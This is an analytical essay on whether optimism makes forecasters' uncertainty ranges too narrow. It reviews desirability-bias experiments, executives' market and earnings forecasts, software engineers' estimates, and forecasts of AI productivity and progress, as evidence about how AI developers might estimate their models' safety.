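A study that collects only probabilities can't show that optimism narrows ranges, even if optimists give higher probabilities. Suppose a developer's evidence about a model's test score implies a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 70. The chance of passing is 69%. The developer will say 84% if optimism raises the mean to 80, or if false certainty halves the standard deviation and leaves the mean at 75. Asking for the chance of scoring above 90 would distinguish the two cases, because the developer would say 16% in the first and about 0.1% in the second.

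False certainty can also look pessimistic. If the mean in the example is 65, the same reduction in uncertainty lowers the stated chance of passing from 31% to 16%.

### Experiments that change what people want

The biggest problem with general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Nile, is that people have no preferred answer, so we would expect optimists to give ordinary ranges even if wishful thinking narrows ranges elsewhere. The French studies are decent evidence against the idea that a flattering self-image makes people too certain of everything, but weak evidence about a developer who forecasts the safety of a product it hopes to sell.

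Experiments on the desirability bias, the tendency to expect an outcome because one wants it, give participants a reason to want a particular outcome. In the classic version, participants learn what share of a deck's cards are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them a point. They then predict whether they will draw one. In a 1953 experiment of this kind, students predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

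Krizan and Windschitl calculated a combined odds ratio of about 2.3 for such predictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 2.7. Encouraging accuracy, with money or instructions, barely reduced the effect (2.1 with encouragement, 2.3 without). The effect was largest when exactly half the cards were marked, perhaps because people relied on their wishes when the evidence favoured neither answer. The odds ratio was 4.3 for those decks and 2.6 when a tenth of the cards were marked, though the variation across decks wasn't significant.

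The effect on stated probabilities is near zero, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.12 standard deviations. But card games are a poor test of this effect, because participants who know that 30% of the cards are marked can simply answer "30%".

Contests are a better test because nobody tells people the odds. Across five experiments with 409 people, wanting one side to win raised its stated probability by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.31). Individual results ranged from −0.21 to 1.30. In two experiments that assigned people to arbitrary darts teams, each side rated its own chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than its opponents rated them. In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, with no bias overall.

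Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, compared predictions and judgements of likelihood about a real basketball game. A coin flip assigned each of 269 students to the red or the white team, and students would get a candy bar if their team won. They watched about six minutes of footage, which stopped with ten seconds left and the white team in possession but one point behind. Some students then predicted the winner, while others said which team was more likely to win. The two questions are logically equivalent and had the same two possible answers, but 75% of the students who made predictions picked their own team, compared with 49% of those who judged likelihood.

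One explanation is that people feel freer to follow a hunch when they make a prediction than when they judge likelihood. *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* had earlier proposed that people assess likelihoods realistically but guess in the direction they want when the choice seems arbitrary. In its card experiments, predictions had two possible answers and probabilities had many. Park and colleagues showed that the difference between predictions and likelihood judgments remains when both have the same number of possible answers. They also asked 101 people how they would interpret each question from a coworker, and "Which team will win?" sounded slightly more like a request for a hunch than "Which team is more likely to win?" (3.3 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). Many of the students who predicted a win for the white team may therefore have known that the red team had the better chance.

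The prize might work by drawing attention to an outcome rather than by making people want it. In a study of World Cup matches, people gave a higher probability to a team whose victory would earn them money. When the researchers drew attention to one team without offering money, people again judged that team more likely to win. *Predicting World Cup results* concludes that an apparent desirability bias may be an effect of salience. That is a serious objection to any experiment in which the reward also makes one outcome more noticeable, but it doesn't rule out the bias. *Not by desire alone* cites later studies that found the bias when desires were randomly assigned, and others that found it when people could earn as much as $50 for accuracy.

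None of these experiments recorded the width of an interval. Krizan and Windschitl's review included only predictions, judgements of likelihood and bets, so it could have missed experiments that recorded intervals. Most of the experiments it covered also couldn't have shown narrowing, because when an outcome is a simple win or loss, the probability of a win describes the whole belief and there is no separate width to narrow. Mayraz's experiment was better suited to detecting narrowing because its wheat prices could take many values, but it asked for confidence ratings instead of intervals. The best-controlled evidence that wishes influence forecasts therefore concerns only where forecasts are centred.

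Even motivation's influence on the centre of people's estimates may depend on how vague the question is. Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, studied how people rate themselves against others, and devoted three of their six experiments to motivation. Wanting to look good inflated people's belief that they were better than average, but the effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers clarified the standard of assessment (experiment 1) or defined the trait more precisely (experiments 2 and 3). Task difficulty affected self-ratings more consistently than motivation did.

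Vague traits let people choose a flattering definition. A cautious driver and a fast one can both think themselves better than average, without either being deluded, if one is thinking of safety and the other of skill. Likewise, a developer who calls a model "safe" can choose what safety means, but has much less choice when reporting the failure rate on a fixed test. The failure rate probably has less motivated bias, but not necessarily none. A wheat price on a given date is well defined, yet Mayraz's students still leaned towards the price that paid them more. Logg and colleagues measured how people placed themselves, not how wide a range they gave, so their results also apply only to the centre of the range.

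### Is overconfidence one trait?

Psychologists disagree about whether a single trait makes people both too optimistic and too certain. If one does, optimistic forecasts should tend to have narrow ranges regardless of which outcome the forecaster wanted.

Li and colleagues are sceptical. They had 381 baseball fans predict game results, solve visual puzzles and guess people's weights from photographs. Fans who overestimated their score on one task were only slightly more likely to do so on another (an average correlation of 0.12). Overplacement, or overrating oneself relative to others, was no more consistent (0.10). Overprecision, or being too certain, was much more consistent (0.68), but the measure was unusual. Fans described how widely other people's scores would vary, and on average they expected too much variation. A habit of drawing wide or narrow curves might explain much of the consistency.

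In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, two teams with opposing views agreed on tests in advance and gave 942 American adults tasks on which performance was practically random, so that differences in skill couldn't explain differences in confidence. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on others, and the teams concluded that overconfidence might be a trait. Li, Hale and Moore took part in this work but later considered it a weakness that it relied on one kind of measure, people's estimates of the probability that they were right on each item. The French students' positive illusions appeared on the same kind of measure, so the result could reflect a general faith in one's own abilities and have little to do with how wide a range people would give. The measure of the trait that Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) developed in *Individual differences in overconfidence* is also mainly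 about overestimation.

The strongest and most recent evidence for a single trait comes from Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026). In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, they analysed overestimation, overplacement and overprecision together and found that all three share a stable "core overconfidence". It was related to how people see themselves, as in narcissism, and to how they think, as in actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlations among the French students. One possible explanation is that combining many measures reveals a common factor that noise obscures when only two are compared.

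Thinking style may matter more for interval width than self-image does. Li and colleagues found that more open-minded thinkers tended to give wider 90% intervals, both for their own scores on the blurred images (a correlation of 0.18) and for the basketball margin (0.23). People who habitually look for reasons they might be wrong have grounds to widen a range, even if they are just as hopeful about the outcome.

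A general trait of overconfidence would make optimism and narrow ranges occur together, but motivated optimism wouldn't be causing the narrowing, because a developer with the trait would also be too certain about a competitor's model. Comparing each person's ranges with and without a stake in the answer would distinguish the trait from the effect of motivated optimism. It would also remove most of the differences in knowledge and habit that make the trait studies hard to interpret.

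## Company executives' forecasts

Executives have more at stake in their forecasts than students do when they estimate facts such as the length of the Nile. Their pay and jobs can depend on the numbers, many of them forecast the same thing every year, and the outcome is usually public within a year or so. A chief executive who predicts her own company's profits is in much the same position as a developer who predicts its own model's performance. This evidence is limited because executives' optimism is not randomly assigned, so a link between optimism and narrow ranges could have many causes.

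### Finance chiefs forecasting the stock market

Every quarter, researchers at Duke University survey chief financial officers, the executives who run companies' finances. They ask each one to forecast the return over the next year from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also ask for a low bound, with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return will be lower, and a high bound, with a 1-in-10 chance that it will be higher. The two bounds form an 80% interval. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed 13,346 of these forecasts from June 2001 to March 2011. The intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

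Returns fell below the intervals 30.5% of the time and above them 33.2% of the time, which suggests the ranges were too narrow rather than misplaced. The market returned an average of 3.1 percentage points less than the chiefs expected, in a decade with two crashes, but an error of that size makes little difference to how often an interval contains the return. If yearly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17.1%, roughly the figure for 2000 to 2018, an 80% interval of the right width would still contain the return 79% of the time even when set 3.1 points too high. A correctly centred interval only 14.3 points wide, about the chiefs' average, would contain it 32% of the time.

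*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and found that the small bias disappeared, with the average forecast and the average return both at 5.0%. The average interval was 14.3 points wide, while the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 spanned 40.6 points. The intervals contained the actual return 31.5% of the time overall, and only 24.0% of the time in the surveys from late 2011 onwards.

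The thousands of forecasts make these figures look more exact than they are, because everyone who answers in the same quarter is forecasting the same return, and one surprise can make all their intervals miss. In the first survey of 2008, all 280 intervals missed because the market then fell by 47%. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of their coverage figure at about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be nearer 25% or nearer 50%, but it is not 80%.

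The shape of the ranges is also hard to reconcile with wishful thinking.

| | 1-in-10 low | Average | 1-in-10 high | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chiefs' forecasts, 2001–2011 | −2.7% | 5.8% | 11.8% | 14.5 points |
| Actual one-year returns, 1950–2011 | −13.4% | 8.4% | 28.8% | 42.2 points |

In Burgh and Melo's model, a forecaster ignores the worst scenarios, which removes the bottom of the range but leaves most of the top. The executives, however, left 8.5 points below their forecast and only 6.0 above it. Compared with history, their lower bound was about 11 points too high and their upper bound 17 points too low, so they neglected booms even more than crashes.

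Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow intervals. In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked executives how many years it would take $1 to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. (The answer is 20.) Executives whose guesses were further off did not give significantly narrower intervals.

This is a very clear case of severe overprecision without average optimism. It doesn't rule out compression, because a general tendency towards narrow ranges could still be stronger in hopeful people. Most finance chiefs presumably prefer a rising market, but they have a much larger stake in their own companies.

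### Do more hopeful chiefs give narrower ranges?

The surveys also asked executives to rate their optimism about their own company's finances from 0 to 100. Across 11,343 responses, more optimistic executives gave narrower intervals for the stock market. The effect was statistically clear but very small. An extra 20 points of optimism, about one standard deviation, went with an interval 0.08 standard deviations narrower, or a little under one percentage point. For forecasts of the average return over ten years, the effect was about a quarter as large, measured in standard deviations.

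The laboratory studies, with samples of a few hundred people, could easily have missed a link this weak, so their null results are compatible with it. The link may not reflect motivation. The analysis compared chiefs in the same quarter and broad industry, which rules out booms as an explanation, but a chief at a steady, profitable company has good reason to be optimistic and may also be used to small fluctuations. A general trait of overconfidence would produce the same result. Optimism about a company also differs from optimism about the stock market. Ben-David and colleagues recorded each chief's expected market return too, which would allow a more direct test, but their article does not give its correlation with interval width.

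In 2007 the researchers asked 331 executives for an 80% interval for the return on their own company's investments that year, which is closer to the developer's situation. The answers implied an average standard deviation of 5.3%, almost the same as the 5.5% usually implied by the executives' ranges for the stock market. A single company's returns normally vary more than the whole market's, so the ranges for their own investments were probably more overprecise. The executives may have narrowed those ranges because they cared more about the investments, or people may use a similar width whatever they are forecasting.

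Differences between executives suggest that narrow ranges come more from habit than from optimism. Executives whose market ranges were one standard deviation narrower than average gave ranges for their own investments that were 0.42 standard deviations narrower. Optimism about the market added almost nothing to this prediction (0.009 standard deviations, p = 0.85). Because the test compares executives with equally wide market ranges, it would miss any optimism that narrowed both ranges together. But the width of an executive's ranges was also fairly stable over time, which also points to habit. The widths of successive one-year market forecasts had a correlation of 0.53.

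In the quarterly averages, the market's return over the previous year had no detectable effect on the executives' forecast or on either bound, so there was no sign that good news made them more hopeful or more sure. They did respond to the VIX, an index of how volatile traders expect the market to be. When it rose by 10 points, the average lower bound fell by 2.3 points and the average forecast by 0.8, while the upper bound hardly moved.

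Forecasts were therefore both higher and narrower in calm markets. Calm markets justify narrower ranges, but anyone who pooled the surveys without allowing for volatility could mistake this pattern for compression. The executives did, however, adjust their ranges too little for volatility. If a 10-point rise in volatility is taken at face value, it should widen an 80% interval by about 26 points, but theirs widened by 2.3. Their intervals contained the actual outcome 51% of the time in the calmer half of the quarters and 23% of the time in the more volatile half.

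### What executives learn from missing

Experience widens finance chiefs' ranges only slightly, even though actual results fall outside them about two years in three. Boutros and colleagues tracked individual chiefs through 4,643 pairs of forecasts made a year apart. After a miss, the next interval was about 2 points wider, up from an average of 12.3. At that rate, a chief would need more than a dozen misses to reach the historical width. The response also faded with practice, from about 3 points after a miss on the first forecast to almost nothing by the ninth.

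The executives who most needed to widen their ranges widened them least after a miss. Those whose first four ranges averaged less than 10 points wide added only 0.3 points after a later miss, while those who started above 20 points added 7.4. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which someone who is too sure of how much the market varies treats a large surprise as a fluke and barely changes their view. Among executives who missed, those who then widened their range were right on the next forecast 29% of the time, compared with 19% for those who didn't.

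Even these modest gains may overstate how much executives learned. People's ranges vary somewhat from one survey to the next for no particular reason. An unusually narrow range is more likely to miss, and the person's next range will probably be closer to their normal width whether or not they have learned anything. Executives whose ranges contained the return narrowed their next range by 5.6 points on average, which also looks at least partly like a move back to their normal width.

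An executive protecting a pleasant belief would presumably respond less to bad surprises than to good ones. The results depend on the statistical method. In the simplest comparison, executives widened their ranges by 4.1 points after the market did worse than their lower bound and by only 0.4 points after it did better than their upper bound. When the analysis adjusts for each executive's habits and the survey date, they widened their ranges by 3.0 points after good surprises and not at all after bad ones. However, the second comparison relies on little variation, because all executives face the same market return, so most misses in any one quarter are on the same side.

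In all three models that Boutros and colleagues tried, executives added more room below their forecast than above it after a return below their range, and did the reverse after a return above it. Bad news made them take bad outcomes more seriously, but not nearly enough.

### Chief executives forecasting their own earnings

Many American companies publish a forecast of their earnings per share for the year, usually as a range such as $0.90 to $1.10. Chief executives badly want these earnings to be good. Hribar and Yang (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting*, reported that overconfident chief executives issue more optimistic forecasts with narrower ranges. At first sight, this finding fits the idea that motivated optimism narrows uncertainty ranges.

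Hribar and Yang couldn't ask the executives how confident they were, so they used two indirect signs. The first came from stock options, which let an executive buy company shares at a fixed price. An executive's salary and career already depend on the company, so once the shares have risen far above that price, it is usually prudent to cash in and invest elsewhere. Hribar and Yang classified executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they kept options they could have used, even though the shares were worth on average 67% more than the fixed price. The second sign came from articles in eight newspapers and magazines. Hribar and Yang counted the articles that called an executive confident or optimistic, subtracted those that used words such as "cautious", "steady" or "frugal", and divided by the number of articles that mentioned the executive.

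They also repeated the analysis with a stricter version of the option measure, based on how long executives held individual batches of options. The table gives the p-values implied by their results.

| Sign of overconfidence | Forecasts | More optimistic? | Narrower range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding options too long | 28,211 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Press descriptions | 7,822 | Yes (p = 0.07) | Yes (p = 0.06) |
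| Stricter option measure | 8,253 | Unclear (p = 0.25) | Yes (p < 0.01) |

Executives who held their options too long gave ranges narrower by about 15% of the average width. The press results are much weaker. Hribar and Yang used one-tailed tests, in which only a result in the predicted direction counts as evidence, and this halves the p-value. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither press result would reach even the lenient 10% significance level.

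The two signs of overconfidence are also almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Hribar and Yang had data on both for 2,366 yearly observations, and 349 of these counted as overconfident on both signs. If the signs were unrelated, the expected number would be 350.

Hribar and Yang acknowledge that their measures "do not distinguish between" optimism and overprecision. An executive might hold on to options because she expects the share price to rise, or because she underestimates how much it could fall. A group containing both kinds of executive would, on average, be more optimistic and give narrower ranges, even if no individual did both. The results for the stricter option measure weakly suggest that the two traits are separate, since the executives it identified gave clearly narrower ranges but were not clearly more optimistic.

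Private information is another possible explanation. Executives who know that business is going well have reason both to keep their stock options and to give a precise forecast. Hribar and Yang reply that these executives' forecasts should then not be too high, but the forecasts in their main sample were. This is a good argument that private information isn't the whole explanation, though it could still explain part of the narrowing.

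### Measuring optimism and width separately

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimism or Over-Precision?*, measured both errors more directly, from the forecasts themselves. They collected 15,303 annual earnings forecasts from 2001 to 2014, of which 13,764 were ranges. For each one, they calculated how far the midpoint was above the actual earnings and how wide the range was, both as a fraction of the share price.

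Some companies' earnings are much harder to predict than others', so differences in raw error and range width would mostly reflect the companies rather than the executives. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated the normal error and width for each forecast from the company's size, profitability, industry and earnings volatility, the disagreement among outside analysts, and the number of days left in the year. They then averaged each executive's departures from these estimates across all of the executive's forecasts. Using these averages, they classified executives above the median for error as optimistic and those above the median for narrowness as overly precise.

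The two measures had a statistically significant correlation of −0.12. Executives who were more optimistic than their circumstances would predict tended to give slightly wider ranges, the opposite of what we would expect if optimism narrowed them.

Overly precise executives also spent more on acquisitions, at 5.4% of their companies' assets a year compared with 4.3% for the others. Optimistic executives spent about the same as everyone else (4.8% against 4.9%). The option-holding measure was almost unrelated to either error, with correlations of 0.02 for optimism and 0.03 for overprecision. Huang and colleagues point out that Malmendier and Tate, the economists who devised the measure, recognized that it could even fall as overprecision rises. Options are worth more when share prices are volatile, so executives who underestimate volatility should value them less. This makes Hribar and Yang's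 one-tailed test for narrower ranges harder to justify.

Volatile earnings could explain the negative correlation, so it does not show that optimism makes people more careful. Large earnings shortfalls are bigger than large windfalls. The 1% of forecasts that were furthest above actual earnings were too high by more than 6.5% of the share price, while the 1% that were furthest below were too low by more than 3.9%. Executives at companies with volatile earnings will therefore tend to look optimistic, and they have good reason to give wide ranges. If the adjustments for volatility were incomplete, that alone could produce a correlation of −0.12. Still, if optimism strongly narrowed ranges, the effect should have shown up in a sample of about a thousand executives with very large stakes in the outcome.

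Actual earnings fell outside the published range 69.8% of the time. This figure is not comparable to the finance chiefs' coverage, because companies don't say how likely earnings are to fall within their ranges. Ranges that miss 70% of the time are far too narrow if they were meant to contain actual earnings 80% of the time, but about right if executives meant only to indicate the most likely outcomes. Comparing executives with each other is more informative. Earnings fell outside the range 73.0% of the time for overly precise executives and 66.8% of the time for the rest. If better information had fully justified the narrower ranges, they would have missed no more often than the others.

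### Published ranges as strategy

Investors punish companies whose earnings fall short of expectations, so executives have good reason to publish a range that the company will probably beat. In American companies' quarterly forecasts from 1996 to 2010, and especially in the later years, executives' true expectations seem to have been near the top of the range rather than the middle. Analysts barely corrected for this. The annual forecasts that Huang and colleagues collected are broadly consistent with this pattern, since the typical result was roughly two-thirds of the way from the midpoint to the upper bound.

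Treating the midpoint of a range as the executive's expectation can create a false link between optimism and narrow ranges, as well as distorting the average bias. Suppose two executives both expect earnings of $1.00 a share. One publishes a range of $0.90 to $1.00 and the other $0.96 to $1.00. If both companies earn $0.95, the first midpoint is exactly right and the second is 3 cents too high. The second executive appears both more optimistic and more precise, though both had the same expectation.

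Hribar and Yang's count of missed forecasts has the same problem. They counted a range as missed when earnings fell below its lower bound, so the second executive's forecast would be a miss and the first one's would be a success. Executives who published narrower ranges for any reason would therefore seem more prone to optimism. This bias works against the result of Huang and colleagues, who used midpoints and still found a negative correlation.

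Setting easy targets can't explain all of the forecasts, though. In Hribar and Yang's main sample, 42% of the forecasts were higher than actual earnings. Executives who were only setting easy targets would not miss them that often. Many of these forecasts were for a full year and came out months before it ended, when the pressure to set a beatable target is probably weaker and there is more room for honest error.

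Executives also choose whether to publish a forecast, and companies in that sample did so in 49% of the years covered. If the least certain executives tend not to publish, the published ranges will be narrower than they would be if every executive had to give one. The same problem could affect AI companies' published estimates. Hribar and Yang tried to correct for selective publication statistically, but their correction assumes that the number of analysts who follow a company affects whether it publishes a forecast and does not otherwise affect the forecast's bias or width.

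The finance chiefs had much less reason to be strategic. They answered a research survey, about half of them anonymously, and forecast a stock market index that none of them could influence. Their ranges were still only about a third as wide as they should have been.

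## Forecasts and safety estimates by people who build AI systems

Software engineers resemble AI developers more than finance chiefs do, because they forecast things they are about to build. Employers routinely ask them how many hours a job will take, and sometimes ask for a minimum and a maximum. A low estimate is usually welcome because it helps win the contract and makes the engineer look capable.

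### Engineers' estimates of their own work

In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken searched more than 100 projects at six organisations for ranges they could check. About 30% of the projects had a minimum and maximum for each activity, but only three had logged their hours in a way that allowed a comparison. Staff on those three projects considered it very unlikely that an activity would fall outside its range, but 33 of the 49 activities did.

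The ranges in those projects were much too narrow. For a 100-hour activity, one project's average range was about 35 hours wide, but it would have needed to be about 300 hours wide to contain the actual figure 90% of the time. Optimism wasn't the problem, since each project's total hours came within 15% of the estimate, and activities were slightly more likely to fall below their estimated minimum than to exceed their maximum.

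In a second study, optimism and narrow ranges appeared together. Jørgensen and colleagues gave 20 professionals the specification of a finished project and asked for a best guess and a 90% range of the hours it required. The project had taken about 2,400 hours. All the guesses were too low, running from 220 to 2,286 hours, and only two of the 20 ranges included 2,400.

The published figures are enough to make the correction for average error described earlier. The average guess was 1,088 hours, which was 1,312 below the actual figure of 2,400. If every range were moved up by 1,312 hours, 10 of the 20 would include the actual figure. Shared optimism therefore accounts for about half of the gap between 10% and 90%. The other half remains because the ranges were too narrow to cover even the engineers' disagreements with one another. This is one project, though, and with different luck it might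 have taken fewer hours.

More optimistic engineers did not give narrower ranges. Among the 20 engineers, the correlation between underestimation and range width as a fraction of the guess was 0.05. Jørgensen and colleagues also compared averages for the four job roles and found a correlation of −0.9, which would mean that the most optimistic roles gave the narrowest ranges. They treat this as only a weak indication. Their caution is justified because there are four data points and averaging the individual figures by role gives a correlation of only about −0.3.

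The project managers and software developers knew most about how to build the system, but none of their ten ranges included the actual figure. The two ranges that did came from engagement managers, who handle contracts and customers. Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that the developers' detailed task lists left out unforeseen work. Leaving out such work, like ignoring the worst scenarios, makes a forecast both too low and too narrow, whether or not anyone hoped for a short project.

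### Are optimistic engineers surer of themselves?

In *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke studied 20 professional software engineers who completed the same five programming tasks. Before each task, the engineers estimated how many hours it would take and gave the probability that the actual hours would be within 10% of the estimate. Most engineers' average probability was 60% or more, but the actual hours fell within that range 15% of the time.

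Bias could explain a good part of that gap, even though it looks like extreme overprecision. The median estimate was 14% below the actual hours. Suppose an engineer would be right to be 60% sure that the actual hours will fall within 10% of the estimate, except that every estimate is 14% too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, the actual hours will fall within that range only about 28% of the time. Like a hit rate, a question about a fixed band around the estimate therefore can't separate bias from overprecision.

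Jørgensen and colleagues' more useful result comes from comparing every possible pair of engineers. In 61% of pairs, the engineer who was more confident on the first three tasks was more optimistic on the last two, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The engineer who was more optimistic on the first three tasks was more optimistic again on the last two in 68% of pairs, so even past optimism predicted later optimism only modestly well.

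With 20 people, a result as far from 50% as 61% would turn up by chance roughly one time in six. It is weak evidence for a link between optimism and certainty, and little evidence about the role of motivation, because everyone had the same stake. A general trait of overconfidence or a poor memory for past work would produce the same pattern. A year later, the researchers asked the engineers how long the tasks had taken. Ten of the 18 who replied couldn't remember and made a new estimate. Their original estimates had been 12% too low on average, and their stated confidence had exceeded their success rate by 49 percentage points. The original estimates of the eight who said they remembered had shown no average bias, and their confidence had exceeded their success rate by 30 points.

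Another of these studies, in which 25 students predicted their marks in a software engineering course, offers a hint of motivation. At the start of the semester, 16 expected an A or a B. That number fell to 10 just before the examination and to 5 just after it, before they knew their results. In the end, 9 got an A or a B. Learning more about their own performance could explain a fall to 9, but it doesn't easily explain the further fall to 5. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that early optimism encourages work and late pessimism guards against disappointment. If developers do the same, their forecasts about next year's model will be more optimistic than their forecasts the week before a test. The students gave no ranges, so the result concerns only their central estimates.

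### What managers reward

Someone who reports a narrow range may be less certain than the range suggests. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 computer science students to estimate the hours a programming task would take and give a range around the estimate. They randomly assigned the students different confidence levels for the range and kept everything else the same. The last column assumes a bell curve and that the 50% group's ranges were the correct width for that confidence level.

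| Confidence requested | Median width, as a fraction of the estimate | Width needed to match the 50% group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The students ignored the percentage. They presumably know the difference between 50% and 99%, and Jørgensen and colleagues expect that anyone asked for both ranges would make the 99% range wider. But people asked for a single range seem to give a customary "minimum and maximum", whatever percentage is on the form. This complicates the earlier suggestion that a pessimistic bound which hardly moves with the requested certainty is a sign of ignored scenarios, because a researcher can use that test only by asking the same person for both ranges.

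Engineers also have a reason to give narrow ranges deliberately. One told the researchers that a very wide range would look like "a total lack of competence". To test whether this fear was justified, Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals, all with some experience of managing projects, the records of two imaginary developers. Both developers had made the same best guesses for five tasks and claimed 90% confidence in their ranges. One had given narrow ranges, three of which contained the actual hours, and the other had given wide ranges, four of which did. 35 of the 37 professionals said that as a manager they would prefer the estimates from the developer with the narrow ranges.

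Seventeen respondents thought the developer with the wide ranges knew more about the uncertainty, and 11 thought the other developer did, so respondents weren't simply confused about who was better calibrated. But 29 thought the developer with the narrower ranges knew more about the task, and only one thought the reverse.

Managers were more tolerant of doubt when an engineer expressed it as a lower probability. In a second comparison, both developers gave identical ranges, which contained the actual hours three times out of five, but one claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%. The managers' preferences split almost evenly, 15 to 14. An honest engineer may therefore be better received by keeping the range and lowering the stated probability than by widening the range.

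This reward for narrowness does not depend on whether the estimate is favourable. A manager who likes definite answers will like a definite "400 hours" as much as a definite "200 hours". If AI companies reward their staff in the same way, their safety estimates will have narrow ranges even when the staff are pessimistic. Researchers who looked only at optimistic forecasts could mistake this effect for compression.

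### What developers expected from AI tools

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has measured optimism among people who work with AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose, for each task, whether the programmers could use AI.

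The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still thought AI had cut the time by 20%, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without AI and compares the times.

Programmers who enjoy using AI may well want it to save them time, but people with less at stake were even more optimistic. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them money for accurate answers. The economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and the machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, predicted 38%. Two earlier experiments on artificial coding tasks had found savings of 21% and 56%, which average 38.5%. An expert could therefore have reached a similar figure from the literature, without wishful thinking.

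The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they made one error that affected every task on which they used AI. Estimating more tasks doesn't average out an error like that, which makes it a serious problem for anyone setting a range. The trial collected only single figures, so it can't show whether the programmers' ranges would have allowed for the error.

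In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

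METR therefore published two confidence intervals and told readers not to rely on them. The intervals account for chance variation among the tasks that programmers submitted, but not for the tasks they chose not to submit. METR believed that by early 2026 AI was probably saving programmers more time than it had a year earlier, but couldn't establish how much from the experiment.

By then, the programmers' expectations did help predict how much time AI would save. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

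### Forecasts of AI progress

People have usually underestimated AI progress, unlike AI's effect on their own work. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders mostly expected progress to be a little faster than it was. Todd estimates that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months.

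People who regard fast AI progress as dangerous have also overestimated its pace, which makes motivated optimism a less convincing explanation for the leaders' error, even though that error is in the direction that helps them raise money. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, largely as a warning. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. A desire for rapid progress can't explain both groups' errors. The groups could still have separate motives, since a warning also gets more attention when the danger is near, but closeness to the technology is a simpler explanation.

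Whether a forecast of fast AI progress is optimistic depends on who made it, because fast progress is good for a company selling AI but worrying to someone who expects the technology to cause a disaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their forecasts for 2025 did not lean consistently towards what they hoped or what they feared. The median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

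In another survey, the groups that were more hopeful about AI also expected faster progress, though wishful thinking may not be the reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over 20 years. Their median dates for AI that can reliably do eight-hour programming tasks were 2028, 2030 and 2037, respectively. People who think AI will soon be capable have good reason to expect more benefits from it, and the groups also differ in what they know. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had underestimated AI more than anyone, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

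Few of these forecasts came with ranges that anyone can score yet, but Todd's did. By October 2026, the outcomes for three of five personal forecasts were inside the stated interval, and the other two forecasts were well below what happened. One of those two predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September.

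If the forecasts were independent, at least two misses in five would happen about 8% of the time with well-calibrated 90% intervals and about 26% of the time with 80% intervals, but they weren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep to the faster trend of the previous year or return to the older, slower one, and that the forecasts were often halfway between the two. Halfway is a defensible best guess, but a forecaster who thinks either trend might hold needs a range that includes both. On the two questions he missed, Todd's range stopped short of the faster trend. This is ordinary overprecision, and the ranges erred in the direction that most observers would call pessimistic about the technology.

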